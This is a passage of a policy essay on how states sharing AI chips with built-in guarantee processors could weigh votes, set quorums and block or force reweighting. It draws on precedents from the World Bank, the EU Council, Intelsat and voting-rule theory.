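A count of chips would treat old and new ones alike. Banyan Hill reports that China received about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips by number but less than 10 per cent of the computing power. Counting data centres would distort the shares further. The United States has 5,427 data centres, 45 per cent of the world's total by Allianz Trade's count, but a much larger share of AI computing power. Data centres also vary greatly in capacity. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest.

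Counting chips in H100-equivalents adjusts for peak speed, but the best chip for training a model may not be the best for running it. In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an index of how many AI agents a chip can serve at once, which also accounts for memory and the connections between chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity on this index grew 4.6 times in a year, compared with 2.6 times for ordinary computing power. Nvidia's Blackwell chips provided about 73 per cent of capacity on the index but only 50 per cent of peak computing power, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). A state that owned mostly Blackwell chips would therefore gain votes if members switched to the index. However, the index is an estimate, and the GB300 achieved only about half the predicted output when Epoch AI tested it on a real model.

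Members should therefore fix the unit for several years at a time and publish the conversion rate for each new chip before anyone buys it in large numbers. Otherwise they would argue about votes whenever a new generation of chips came out.

#### Data centres with foreign owners or users

A single data centre can involve several countries. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that Chinese companies rented about a fifth of their computing power abroad in November 2026, mostly in Johor, Malaysia. Data centres there use American technology to serve Chinese customers, and the company that owns the building may be from a fourth country. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, a 2025 study, warned that a cluster's location does not necessarily determine who uses it.

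The United States now restricts some chip exports according to who will use the chips. Under a rule that the Commerce Department issued on 16 November 2026, an overseas data centre needs a licence to receive chips if it gives Chinese companies access to more than roughly 760 H100s' worth of computing power. The rule covers any company whose ultimate parent is Chinese. A vote formula could trace users in the same way, but leases can change within weeks. In early November, Oracle cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to the Chinese company Tencent. Estimates of the rented share also vary. ChinaTalk put it at more than a third in April, before building a new model.

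Location would be a safer basis for votes than ownership because it is easier to check and the host government can cut off the power or seize the chips. However, it would give Malaysia credit for computing power that Malaysians mostly do not use. As a compromise, the members could split each data centre's votes equally between the host and the owner's home state.

#### Building for votes

A formula also gives states a reason to acquire whatever it counts. One per cent of the world's AI computing power in January 2026 was about 150,000 H100-equivalents, which would have cost billions of dollars. The chips would also lose voting weight quickly. Stanford HAI reports that world capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, chips worth one vote today would be worth 0.3 of a vote in a year.

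Few states would spend so much on an ordinary vote, but D might pay it for a veto. If the formula counted computing power by location, D could also attract foreign data centres with tax breaks, which would cost far less. If several members did this, an agreement to restrain AI development would reward them for building more computing power. Weighting votes by the square root of each member's share would weaken the incentive. A member with a 72 per cent share would then have about 2.7 times the votes of a member with 10 per cent, instead of 7.2 times.

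### The parts of a formula

A formula for recalculating votes needs a set of inputs and a weight for each. If computing power and chip production each counted for half, and state A had 30 per cent of the computing power and 26 per cent of the production, its measured share would be 28 per cent. The IMF's quota formula combines four economic measures in a similar way.

The members also need an averaging period, so that one unusual year does not move many votes. How they calculate the average matters when the total is growing quickly. Josh You estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If members added up four years of sales at that rate, the latest year would account for 62 per cent of the total, so the average would smooth very little. Averaging each year's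 percentage share instead would give every year equal weight. For the United States, the five shares from 2022 to the first half of 2026 average 66 to 68 per cent, while its share of all the computing power delivered is 72 per cent. A long period would also keep counting chips that were no longer useful for frontier work.

A cap limits the largest share. Suppose four members measured 50, 20, 20 and 10 per cent and the cap was 35. The 15 points above the cap would go to the other three in proportion, giving 35, 26, 26 and 13. With a policy threshold of 70 per cent, a cap of 30 would prevent any member from vetoing a policy update alone, since a blocking share has to exceed 30. A floor guarantees a minimum share. Small states might ask for one so that their votes could still affect a result, while A might ask for a floor of 31 per cent, which would make its veto permanent. The floor could therefore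 affect the distribution of power more than the method of counting wafers and H100-equivalents, even if founders spent months arguing about that method.

Finally, the formula needs a date for the measurements and a later date for the new votes to take effect. Epoch AI notes that chips can take time to come online after delivery, so the members would have to decide whether to count chips when they are delivered or when they come online. If they measured stocks on a single day, a state could borrow or lease chips for that day. Averaging over the whole year would make that more expensive. The time between the two dates should be long enough to settle disputes and for chips to install the new voting weights. If members are still arguing when it ends, the previous votes should continue, or a state that expected to lose could gain by delaying.

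When a treaty formula changes the members' votes, the chips still have to be updated with the new weights. With a stored list of keys, the founders could sign a rule in advance telling chips to accept a yearly table of weights from a statistical office, as long as no member's share moved by more than a few points. The office's signing key would then need almost as much protection as the members' own keys. With a divided private key, the members would have to reshare the key after every recalculation. The others cannot do this without A, so A could keep the new weights from taking effect by refusing to take part.

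### Closing the gap gradually

Suppose A has 40 per cent of the votes when its measured share is 28. It would lose its veto over policy updates at once if the formula applied the new figure in full. The members could instead close a quarter of the remaining gap every year. A's gap is 12 points, so it loses 3 points the first year, a quarter of the remaining 9 the next, and so on. After *t* recalculations, its share is

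28 + 12 × 0.75*ᵗ*

In the table's hypothetical case, D's measured share has risen from 15 to 27 per cent, while B's and C's shares stay at 25 and 20. If every member follows the same rule, the shares still add up to 100.

| Recalculation | A's share (%) | D's share (%) | A can block a policy update alone | D can block an access-structure change alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40 | 15 | yes | no |
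| 1 | 37 | 18 | yes | yes |
| 2 | 34.75 | 20.25 | yes | yes |
| 3 | 33.06 | 21.94 | yes | yes |
| 4 | 31.80 | 23.20 | yes | yes |
| 5 | 30.85 | 24.15 | yes | yes |
| 6 | 30.14 | 24.86 | yes | yes |
| 7 | 29.60 | 25.40 | no | yes |

A keeps its veto over policy updates until the seventh recalculation. D gains a veto over access-structure changes at the first recalculation, after which the other three members cannot expel it. Vote shares change gradually, but a member's power changes abruptly when its share crosses a threshold. Under a smoothing rule, one member can therefore keep a veto for years while another gains one within months.

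Small differences in the data have large effects near the threshold. If A's measured share were 29 per cent instead of 28, its veto would last until the ninth recalculation. At 30 per cent the veto would never end, because A's share of the votes would fall towards 30 per cent without reaching it. A would have good reason to spend years disputing two percentage points. If the members issued exactly 100 whole votes, rounding A's 30.14 to 30 would also end its veto a year early.

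The speed of adjustment is negotiable. If half the gap closed each year, A's veto would end at the third recalculation. If A instead lost a fixed two points a year, its veto would end at the fifth recalculation and it would reach 28 at the sixth. The fixed rule is easier to predict and closes the gap completely, which a proportional rule never quite does.

### Votes that follow coffee, population and telephone traffic

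The International Coffee Agreement of 2007 recalculated votes every year. Exporting countries shared 1,000 votes and importing countries another 1,000. Each member received five basic votes, and the rest depended on its average volume of coffee exports or imports over the previous four calendar years. No member could hold two thirds or more of the votes on its side. If members could not reach consensus, a decision needed 70 per cent of the votes on each side.

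States could accept this because changing the votes among exporters never gave exporters power over importers, or the reverse. The data were also hard to falsify, because both buyers and sellers recorded the coffee trade. The agreement was due to expire after ten years unless members extended it, which gave them a regular opportunity to renegotiate the formula. A chip arrangement could use the same two-sided structure, with one set of votes for production and another for computing power. The founders would not have to decide how many wafers equal a data centre, and the Netherlands and South Korea would have real influence on the production side. But if decisions needed 70 per cent of the votes on each side, any state with more than 30 per cent on either side would have a veto, and on present figures the United States would have one on the computing side for years.

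The Council of the European Union shows how difficult it can be to change a voting formula. Under the Treaty of Nice, Germany had 29 votes and Spain and Poland had 27 each, although Germany had more than twice Poland's population. A proposal to count population directly contributed to the collapse of a summit in December 2003, when Spain and Poland refused to give up their advantage. Poland later suggested using the square root of population, which would have narrowed the gap with Germany. This suggestion was not adopted, but Poland did secure a delay. The Treaty of Lisbon, signed in 2007, kept the old votes until November 2014 and let any member insist on them for a particular decision until the end of March 2017.

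Most EU Council decisions now need the support of 55 per cent of member states, representing 65 per cent of the EU's population. Blocking a proposal takes at least four members, so the three largest states cannot do it alone. The Council updates the population figures every January from official statistics, with little dispute. Population changes slowly, and no government can raise it quickly to gain votes. The formula is in the treaties, and every member state must agree to change it. A chip formula would probably need revision much sooner, because its units could become obsolete within a few years.

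Intelsat, the international satellite organisation that began in 1964, is a closer parallel, because it tied votes to the use of a new technology that one country dominated. According to Forethought, Intelsat's founders first estimated each member's use from international telephone traffic. They also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, which raised the American share because of Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. The United States started with 60.1 per cent of the votes. Newcomers together could hold at most 17 per cent, so the American share could not fall below 50.5 per cent.

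The allies still had some influence. Important decisions needed the American votes plus another 12.5 per cent, which required some European support. If members could not agree within 60 days, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 per cent for certain decisions, including those on budgets and launches. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly that, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them. In practice, most decisions were unanimous.

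European governments accepted these terms partly because they could not build a rival system, and partly because the agreement was temporary. It obliged the United States to convene negotiations on a permanent one, and everyone expected the American technological lead to shrink in the meantime. The permanent agreement took effect in 1973. It kept the link between votes and use but capped the American share at 40 per cent, however much the country used the system. Votes were also tied to investment. Members put capital into the system and earned a return, so a state with a larger share had more money at stake.

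The United States gave up later influence in return for speed and control over the early decisions. Its share of new computing power has been growing, and Forethought recognises that a state whose dominance is increasing may be less willing to make such a trade for AI chips. But Forethought notes that the United States depends more on its allies for chips than it did for satellites, which gives Taiwan and the Netherlands more bargaining power than Europe had in 1964.

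## What quorum may change the access structure

The founders require 85 votes for an access-structure change and 70 for a policy update. The higher quorum adds little protection unless the chips can distinguish the two kinds of update. Petrie and Aarne would allow an update to change who approves later updates and how many votes those updates need. If 70 votes are enough to replace the code that counts votes, they are enough to change anything, including the access structure.

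### How 80 votes can remove a member

A, B and D hold 80 votes, five too few to expel C. They could instead write a policy update, such as one that lowers the limit on training runs, and put new approval code in the same firmware file. The new code would ignore C's key. Each chip would treat the file as a policy update, count 80 votes under the old code and install the file. C could refuse to install it on its own chips, but those chips would lock when the current rules expired, and C could not extend the rules with its 20 votes.

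Only two groups of founders have enough votes for a policy update but too few for an access-structure change. A, B and D have 80 votes and could remove C, while A, C and D have 75 and could remove B. B and C are also the only founders that gain a veto from the 85-vote quorum, since A can already block policy updates and D can block neither kind of change. The loophole therefore cancels the whole benefit of requiring 85 votes.

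*Choosing How to Choose* (Barberà and Jackson, 2004) describes a similar loophole that Californians used in 2000. School bond and tax measures needed two thirds of the vote, but a ballot proposition could change that requirement with a simple majority. Proposition 39 lowered the threshold to 55 per cent and passed with 53.4 per cent of the vote, less than either the old or the new threshold.

*A Fossilised Constitution?* (2004) examines a two-step version that constitutional lawyers call double amendment. Legislators first repeal the clause that protects a provision, then amend the provision. If the founders' 85-vote rule covered the member list but not the thresholds, A, B and D could lower the 85 to 70 in one update and delete C's key in the next, obeying the rules in force each time. Suber's *Paradox of Self-Amendment* distinguishes clauses that protect only other provisions from clauses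 that also protect themselves. The founders need the second kind, so that changing the number 85 or the code that reads it also requires 85 votes.

Some policy updates would shift power without changing the list, the weights or the thresholds. Gafni (2025), in *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions*, studies blockchain organisations whose members vote with tokens. A motion to pay interest on tokens gives the largest holders still more votes, even though it looks like ordinary business. Gafni believes such motions can make a constitution "a dead letter". If votes in a chip arrangement depended on registered computing power, a policy update that changed which chips the registry counted would also shift votes. The founders would have to apply the 85-vote rule to those updates too.

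### Protecting the approval code

The founders could create a separate root authority, as TUF does for software updates. Each state would hold a root key as well as a policy key. Only root signatures carrying 85 votes could change the member list, the thresholds or the approval code. The states would have to guard and back up twice as many keys. A bigger problem is that if all code needed root approval, A, B or C could each hold up an urgent security repair and bargain over it.

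To avoid that, the founders could let 70 votes change some code, as long as that code runs in a sandbox, an isolated part of the guarantee processor that cannot write to the memory where the list is stored. A new safety test for models could then pass as a policy update, but a flaw in the sandbox would reopen the loophole.

A separate root key does not help if a policy update can delete the instruction to check it. The founders could therefore put the approval code in read-only memory, outside the updateable firmware. This code would run first, count the votes on each new file, and be the only code able to change the list. A coalition with 80 votes could then replace everything on the chip except the approval code.

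Nobody could repair the counter either. A flaw that made it accept forged signatures could let an attacker take over every chip that contained it. A flaw that made it fail on lists of more than 16 entries would prevent the arrangement from ever admitting a seventeenth member. The permanent baseline that FlexHEG chips might fall back on has the same weakness. Careful review beforehand would help, but an audit missed the flaw in drand's resharing software.

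The founders could reduce the risk by keeping the permanent code very short and requiring signatures under two different schemes, so that breaking one would not be enough. Aarne and Petrie expect outsiders to find it easier to verify firmware than physical defences. They suggest building on open-source security projects such as OpenTitan (a security chip) and seL4 (the core of an operating system).

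Another remedy is a check that detects access-structure changes and requires 85 votes for them. This is easy for data, because the chip can compare the new table of members and weights with the old one. The check is unreliable for code, because no general procedure can determine from a program's text what it will do in every case. A new version might count votes correctly for six months and then ignore C's signature. The check would therefore have to treat every change to unsandboxed code as an access-structure change, so security repairs would again need A, B and C.

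Even a perfect check would protect only C's vote. A, B and D could still pass a policy update that slowed the type of chip C uses most. Aarne and Petrie considered rules about future rules as a defence against such abuse, but found it difficult to define precisely a ban on updates that disadvantage a particular state.

The safest combination is probably a short permanent vote counter, a root quorum for the list and most code, and a quorum of 70 for numerical limits and sandboxed tests. This combination makes some repairs slower, but without it B and C would have little reason to trust the 85-vote rule.

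### Why one divided key cannot have two quorums

If the members divide a single private key, the chip cannot distinguish a policy update with 70 per cent support from an access-structure change with 85 per cent, because the complete signature is the same whichever shares produced it. A, B and D, who hold 16 of the 20 shares (80 per cent), could therefore sign a file even if the founders had labelled it "access-structure change".

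The founders therefore need two private keys, a policy key that requires 14 shares and a root key that requires 17. The chips store both public keys and replace either one only on a signature made with the root key. The root key is easier to lose. If B accidentally destroyed its five shares, the others could still use the policy key with their 15, but nobody could use the root key again.

Even with two keys, A, B and D can reshare the policy key without C. The chips could require a new certificate for the policy key every six months, signed with the root key. C could then refuse to sign the next certificate until it got its shares back. But A, B and C could each refuse to sign over any other demand too, because the chips would accept no new rules once the certificate lapsed.

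### Five possible quorums

Once the chips can enforce a special quorum, the founders have to choose one. The table shows whose signatures five different rules would require for three changes: admitting E with 25 votes, changing the founders' votes to match the production shares in the earlier example, and removing C after it has stopped signing.

| Quorum | E joins with 25 votes | Votes become A 25, B 25, C 20, D 30 | Removal of a silent C |
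|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary threshold (70%) | A and any two of B, C, D | A and any two of B, C, D | A, B, D |
| Higher supermajority (85%) | A, B, C | A, B, C | impossible |
| Unanimity | A, B, C, D | A, B, C, D | impossible |
| 70%, plus every member that loses votes | A and any two of B, C, D | A and any two of B, C, D | impossible |
| 85% under both old and new weights | A, B, C, E | A, B, C, D | impossible |

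The ordinary threshold is the most flexible, but it would let A and two partners expel the remaining founder. A supermajority of 85 per cent, which the International Monetary Fund also requires for changes to its quotas, protects B and C but not D. Unanimity protects everyone but lets even the smallest member block a reform.

Requiring the consent of every member that loses votes limits the protection to the states that need it. If a 70 per cent threshold were the only requirement, A, B and D could move five votes from C to D, but under this rule they would also need C's signature. The founders would have to define a loss carefully, because when E joins, each founder keeps all its votes but A's share falls from 40 per cent to 32 and the others' shares fall in proportion. If a smaller share counts as a loss, every accession needs unanimity. If only a drop in the number of votes counts, large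 accessions can dilute a founder's share without its consent.

Requiring approval under both the old and new weights gives the newcomer a say in its own admission. If E joins with 25 votes, the total rises to 125 and the 85 per cent threshold is 106.25, or 107 whole votes. The four founders have only 100 votes between them, so they cannot pass the change under the new weights without E. A, B, C and E together have 110 votes, which is enough, while A, B, D and E have 105, which is not. Fewer than 18 votes would not give E a blocking share, so it would need separate protection against being listed by the founders without its consent.

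For a reweighting, the double test also gives a veto to the member that gains votes. D would be unlikely to refuse an increase from 15 votes to 30, but it could hold out for 35.

Only the ordinary threshold lets the others remove C once it has stopped signing. The loophole in the approval code would also let them proceed if C's key were permanently lost, so founders who close it need another way to do so. They could make each member's key expire unless the member renews it with a signature every year. A chip would then drop C's votes from the total if no renewal arrived. But someone who controls the delivery of updates could remove C's votes by withholding its renewal.

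### Which rules survive a vote on themselves

The economists Barberà and Jackson modeled voters who can vote to change their own voting rule. Each of the *n* voters has one vote. An ordinary proposal needs at least *s* votes to pass, and a change to *s* needs at least *S*. Each voter has a fixed probability of supporting a future proposal, independent of how the others vote. A voter scores 1 if the result matches its view and 0 if not. The voters choose between rules before they know which proposals will come up.

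Let *Uᵢ*(*s*) be the probability that voter *i* gets the outcome it prefers under rule *s*. The pair (*s*, *S*) is self-stable if, for every alternative *s′*, fewer than *S* voters have *Uᵢ*(*s′*) > *Uᵢ*(*s*), so no alternative to *s* can win *S* votes.

Voters who are more likely than others to support a proposal prefer a lower threshold. If all voters are equally likely to support a proposal, they all prefer a simple majority, even if each opposes 99 per cent of proposals, because however the votes split, any one voter is more likely to be on the larger side.

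Barberà and Jackson call it "dangerously simplistic" to use the same rule for ordinary decisions and for amendments, because some groups then have no self-stable rule. A constitution that requires a simple majority for ordinary decisions and unanimity for amendments is self-stable in every group, since at least one voter will always object to raising the majority and at least one to lowering it. The common practice of requiring a two-thirds majority for amendments instead is not always self-stable. In a group of 16 where 11 voters support nearly every proposal and five support almost none, the 11 would want to lower the threshold for ordinary decisions, and at just over two thirds of the group they have enough votes to do it.

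One of their examples can be adapted to five states with one vote each. Three states support half of all proposed updates, the fourth supports three in eight and the fifth three in sixteen. The first three prefer a threshold of two votes, the fourth prefers three and the fifth prefers four. If the current threshold also applies to votes on changing it, the fourth and fifth states can use their two votes to raise a threshold of two to three. The first three states can then use their three votes to lower it back to two.

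A separate amendment quorum ends the cycle. If changing the threshold takes three votes, only a threshold of two is self-stable. If it takes four, thresholds of two and three are both self-stable. If it takes all five, a threshold of four is self-stable as well, although four of the five states would like to lower it. Raising the amendment quorum *S* therefore makes more thresholds self-stable, including some that most members dislike.

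The preferences behind the cycle are very weak. Thresholds of two and three give different results only when exactly two states support an update. The first state is one of those two with probability 92/512 and one of the three opponents with probability 91/512, so it prefers the lower threshold by a margin of 1/512. The model assumes that changing the rule takes no time, money or effort. If it did, the states would probably leave the rule alone.

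### Unequal votes

Barberà and Jackson acknowledge that equal votes do not describe bodies such as the IMF. In *On the self-(in)stability of weighted majority rules* (2016), Azrieli and Kim extended the model to weighted votes and found that only a few rules of a very particular form are self-stable. Gafni describes these as rules under which every member with a veto must agree, along with a certain number of the other members, who all have equal influence. The founders' policy rule has this form, because an update needs A and any two of B, C and D.

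The founders' separate amendment rule is harder to judge. If each founder supports half of all updates, independently of the others, A gets its way 75 per cent of the time, and B, C and D 62.5 per cent each. Suppose A, B and C then use their 85 votes to expel D and keep the policy threshold at 70 per cent, which is 60 of the remaining 85 votes. A policy update now needs A and either B or C. A gets its way 87.5 per cent of the time, B and C stay at 62.5 per cent, and D falls to 50 per cent, the rate for a state with no influence on the outcome.

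B and C gain nothing from the expulsion, so D is safe by Barberà and Jackson's definition. *Minimal Stable Voting Rules* (2025) uses a stricter test. It assumes that members want only power, and that a change can pass if at least one member of a sufficient coalition gains and none loses, because the winners can compensate the rest. D could be expelled under this test, because A could offer B and C a supply of chips, or support on another matter, in return for their signatures.

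*Minimal Stable Voting Rules* also requires the amendment rule to withstand attempts to use it to change itself, a condition Barberà and Jackson leave out. Under the paper's assumptions, an amendment rule is stable only if some member has a veto, as the five permanent members of the Security Council do over amendments to the UN Charter. Requiring a simple majority for ordinary decisions and two thirds for amendments is always unstable. The founders' 85-vote rule is more stable, because A, B and C must all agree to change it and none of them would want to share its veto.

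Gafni reaches the opposite conclusion about unanimity. In that model, voters who want to win as many decisions as possible would replace unanimity with some kind of majority rule, because they would rather lose sometimes than do nothing. Under one set of assumptions, a series of votes can lead from any other rule to dictatorship. But Gafni's voters look only one step ahead, while governments usually look further when asked to give up a veto.

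Which view is right depends on how much members lose when they fail to agree. If the chips lock as soon as the rules expire, deadlock harms members badly, and even a state with a veto might accept a lower quorum. If a majority can extend the old rules, deadlock does less harm and vetoes are more likely to last.

None of these models lets a member leave, but D could start making chips without guarantee processors if the others treated it badly. The assumption that members vote independently is also doubtful, because allies tend to support the same updates. Barberà and Jackson's voters care as much about passing a change they support as about blocking one they oppose, whereas a state might care far more about stopping one hostile rule than about passing ten useful ones. The models are most useful for showing which members could agree on a change, and are a weak basis for predicting how long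 an arrangement would last.

### An amendment rule that amends itself

Barberà and Jackson mention that a third rule could govern changes to *S*, a fourth changes to the third, and so on. The founders avoid this by letting 85 votes change the 85-vote rule. Alf Ross, a Danish jurist, argued that a constitution's supreme amendment clause could not authorize its own amendment without contradiction.

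Suber's simplified version of the puzzle applies equally well to the founders. Their first rule makes an access-structure change valid if and only if it has 85 votes, and they use it to adopt a second rule that raises that number to 90. The second rule is valid only because the first one is, yet the two contradict each other about a change with 87 votes. Ross concluded that nobody could logically derive the new rule from the old one. He also held that a clause referring partly to itself is meaningless to that extent, as Clark explains in *Self Amendment Paradox*. To resolve the puzzle, Ross supposed an unwritten higher rule, which nobody can amend, requiring people to obey the existing authority until it names a successor.

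The simplest reply is that the two rules apply at different times. The first governs changes until the members adopt the second, which governs them from then on. Suber adds that legislatures have amended many amendment clauses, and that courts accept the results even if logicians object. A chip works this way. It checks the new list against the old threshold, replaces the old list, and uses the new threshold from the next update onwards.

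Ross's higher rule has a close counterpart in hardware. Approval code in read-only memory makes the chip accept any list that the current members have properly signed, and no vote can change that code. Suber's reply applies less well to chips, because a chip has no court. If the treaty allowed expulsion only for cheating, and A, B and C expelled D over a trade dispute, every chip would still accept their signatures. A tribunal could rule that the expulsion was illegal, but D would get its votes back only if A, B and C signed another list.

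### How high to set the quorum

A high quorum gives a state reason to trust the arrangement it is joining. E has to register its chips, fit guarantee processors to them and accept rules that other states help to write. If 70 per cent of the votes could change the membership, expelling E would take 88 of the 125 votes. The four founders have 100, so they could expel E the day after it complied. At 85 per cent they would need 107 and could not expel E without its signature. Founders A, B and C, at least, have the same interest in protection from the other founders.

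The same rule preserves an outdated distribution of votes. When D makes 30 per cent of the chips but has only 15 votes, any correction needs A's signature, even though A would lose 15 votes. A higher quorum also allows more members to block. At most three members can have a blocking share at 70 per cent, but as many as six can at 85. Self-stability does not justify such a result, and Barberà and Jackson say explicitly that they do not aim to show which constitutions are better.

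States sometimes give up vetoes voluntarily. Gafni quotes a European Union law textbook's argument that unanimity protects a state only if the state gains more from blocking action than from enabling it. Britain's Conservatives accepted fewer vetoes in the European Community because unanimity was obstructing the market liberalisation they wanted. A founder that feared a fast-moving AI risk more than a hostile rule might make the same choice.

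Members who cannot meet the quorum may bypass it. *Minimal Stable Voting Rules* observes that constitutional voting rules usually change by other means, such as wars and uprisings. Gafni gives a milder example. The Articles of Confederation, the first constitution of the United States, required all 13 states to agree to an amendment, but the present Constitution provided that it would take effect once nine had ratified it. A, B and D could similarly build new chips with a list that omitted C. The old list would still govern the chips already in use, but within about four years most of those would no longer matter for frontier AI. A high quorum therefore protects a member for roughly that long if the others control enough chip production to start again.

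The argument for a high quorum is therefore strongest for expulsions, thresholds and the approval code, where a change can immediately destroy a member's protection. It is weaker for weights, which are supposed to follow production and computing power. The founders could require 85 votes to change the formula for calculating weights but no vote to apply it. They would have to agree on the formula at the start, while none of them knew whose share would grow. In Barberà and Jackson's model, too, votes on rules matter only while voters are uncertain. Once they know who supports a proposal, either its supporters already have enough votes to pass it or its opponents have enough to stop them from lowering the threshold.

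## How founders block reweighting and what makes them yield

Once D makes 30 per cent of the chips with only 15 votes, matching votes to production would take away 15 of A's 40 votes and its veto over policy updates. A can block the change by refusing to sign it. But open refusal invites retaliation, so A might prefer to start a long argument about statistics, which can achieve the same result more quietly. Members of the World Bank, which lends to developing countries and allocates votes by shareholding, have used most of these methods since 2008. Shared keys would make several more methods possible, and a court could do little about some of them.

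### Vetoes, delay and bargaining

Unlike a formal veto, a blocking share is lost if the member's voting weight falls too far. The United States has a blocking share at the World Bank because it holds 15.87 per cent of the votes and amending the founding articles takes 85 per cent. It cannot block an issue of new shares on its own, because that takes only 75 per cent. *The World Bank shareholding review* (2025), by the Bretton Woods Project, a campaign group, therefore overstates the American veto when it describes it as covering all major decisions.

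The Bank's articles also give every member something close to a formal veto over losing voting power. The Bank changes voting power by issuing new shares, and each member may buy enough of them to keep its existing percentage. *How Western states keep the lead in the World Bank* (Vestergaard and Wade, 2025) points out that any country about to lose voting power can therefore prevent the loss, as long as it pays for the shares. The founders of a chip arrangement would create a similar obstacle if they required the consent of every member that would lose votes.

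Members of the Bank have still reallocated some votes. Between 2008 and the reform of 2018, China's share rose from 2.78 to 5.71 per cent. Japan, Britain and France each lost about 13 per cent of their voting power, while the United States lost about 3 per cent and stayed above the 15 per cent it needs to block amendments. The veto may explain why the United States lost less, but so may the size of its economy. Its share of the world economy is larger than its 16 per cent of the votes, so a neutral formula might not have reduced its voting share at all.

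Slow ratification has held up later changes. The Bank's members agreed on a reform in 2010 but had not finished carrying it out in 2015, when most directors wanted to complete such reforms before moving more votes. In 2020 opponents of change argued that it was too soon, because members were still buying shares from the 2018 reform. Several developing countries never bought the shares they had won in 2010, often because their parliaments did not approve the purchase, and developing countries' combined voting power slipped from the agreed 47.19 per cent to 46.9. If a chip treaty required every parliament to approve each reweighting, D could lose its new votes because its own legislature was slow.

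Disputes over the formula can last even longer. The Bank's members all endorsed "equitable voting power", but Vestergaard and Wade found that they meant different things by it. Large developing countries wanted each state's votes to match its economic weight. Rich countries wanted developing countries as a group to move towards 50 per cent of the votes, which would let the rich keep their majority. In 2016 the members finally agreed on a formula that gave 80 per cent of the weight to GDP and 20 per cent to contributions to the Bank's fund for the poorest countries. Developing countries had also asked to count the interest they had paid on their loans, but the majority refused.

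The formula was only a guide, so it did not settle the matter. In 2020, 43 countries had too few votes under the formula, four of them by more than 100 per cent. Directors with just over half the votes nevertheless supported ending the review without change. Directors who wanted to continue it had just over 20 per cent, and the rest took no position.

A member can also make its consent depend on something else. In March 1926 Brazil blocked Germany's permanent seat on the Council of the League of Nations, where decisions required unanimity, because it wanted a permanent seat too. Lipscy recounts in *Renegotiating the World Order* that Brazil and Spain announced their withdrawal that June and rejected a compromise of "semi-permanent" seats that depended on re-election. Spain later changed its mind, but Brazil left for good. Germany took its seat in September. A could similarly link D's votes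 to a trade dispute or Taiwan's status.

A treaty can deal with some of these tactics by setting a date after which silence counts as ratification, and by sending disputes about the formula to arbitrators while the timetable continues. It cannot easily forbid linkage, since a state does not have to give its real reason for refusing. Regular automatic recalculation would at least give members fewer occasions to bargain.

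### Blocking through the chips

With a divided key, A can block a reweighting by not taking part in the resharing, which leaves the others two shares short. A court could rule that A must take part, but the others would still lack those shares if A refused. Neither B nor C can block a resharing of the policy key on its own, but either can block a resharing of the root key, which requires 17 shares.

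If a simple majority of votes can extend the current rules, A and any one partner can resist in two ways. They can refuse the extension and let every chip lock, but this threat is not very credible from a state with large data centres of its own, unless it has a stock of unrestricted chips. They can also pass the extension and keep the old rules and votes in force, which harms them much less.

The methods that can keep a newcomer's votes from counting also work against a signed reweighting. A could delay installing the new list on chips in its own territory, and the state that hosts the assembly plant could load outdated or false keys.

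The table shows how far a court or tribunal could help against each method.

| Method | Who can use it | What a legal decision can do |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing to sign the new weights | A, B or C | Penalise the refusal, but not replace the signature |
| Delaying ratification | Any member whose ratification the treaty requires | Enforce a deadline, if the treaty has one |
| Disputing the formula | Any member | Settle the figures |
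| Linking the vote to other demands | Any member that can refuse | Very little |
| Refusing to reshare the policy key | A | Penalise the refusal, but not supply the shares |
| Withholding an extension | A and one partner, or B, C and D together | Nothing that would unlock the chips |
| Keeping chips on the old list | The state where the chips are | Order private owners to update |
| Loading outdated or false keys | The state that hosts assembly | Order inspections and recalls, but not repair chips with false keys |

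Penalties might still persuade A to sign. But a legal decision can't change the votes directly unless the founders have arranged for the chips to accept new weights without A's signature.

A veto is most dangerous when the state holding it has secretly freed its own chips from the rules and wants to keep everyone else's under them. Aarne and Petrie think this possibility alone could make chips that enforce shared rules unacceptable to important states, and that other states might take drastic action to prevent such an advantage.

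The founders could reduce the danger by letting any three of the four approve a temporary release, which would switch every chip to a looser set of rules that all four had agreed on in advance. No single state could then keep the others under limits it had escaped. Because the looser rules would already be written, the three could not add other changes. However, three founders that wanted fewer limits could also use the release, so it would have to be short and hard to repeat.

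### The case for founder vetoes

Under the new weights, A could lose more than prestige, because B, C and D would together hold 75 votes and could pass a rule aimed at A's chips. A might therefore reasonably refuse to join without a veto.

A declining founder could also be more dangerous without a veto than with one. Aarne and Petrie observe that a state with a strong military that is falling behind in AI may feel pressure to use its military advantage before it loses it. A lasting say over the rules would give it a reason to wait. On this argument, the founder should keep its veto even when its share of production no longer justifies one.

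Aarne and Petrie also consider welcoming vetoes instead of limiting them. If AI development could threaten everyone's survival, perhaps it should continue only with the consent of all the major parties. A state or group with a veto might use it to demand better safety or a fairer distribution of the benefits. To limit the damage from a deadlock, Aarne and Petrie suggest applying the veto only to chips used for AI research, while chips that run finished models fall back on the baseline.

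The World Bank's founders defend their position partly on the grounds that they fund the bank. "Since when do the customers control a bank?" one director from a rich country asked Vestergaard and Wade. Chip-producing founders could make a similar argument against states that only buy chips, but not against D, which now makes more chips than A.

The founders could protect A without its 40 votes by requiring its signature on every policy update, and then allocate votes according to production. But if the weights became 25, 25, 20 and 30, an update would still need A and any two of the others, as before. D would have twice as many votes but no more influence over policy updates, and would gain only a veto over access-structure changes. To give D more say over policy, the founders would have to require its signature too, or require A's only for rules that affect A in particular, which are hard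 to define.

### Whether alternatives make founders yield

A dissatisfied member has more bargaining power if it can get what it wants elsewhere. Lipscy (2015), in *Explaining Institutional Change*, tested this by comparing the World Bank with the IMF. The two have the same members and internal rules, so these cannot explain why the World Bank redistributes influence faster. But they do different work. A government that wants to fund development can use its own aid agency, a regional bank or a charity instead of the World Bank. Emergency lending in a financial crisis is harder to replace, because it benefits from a single institution that can monitor every country, raise large sums quickly and take the blame for unpopular conditions.

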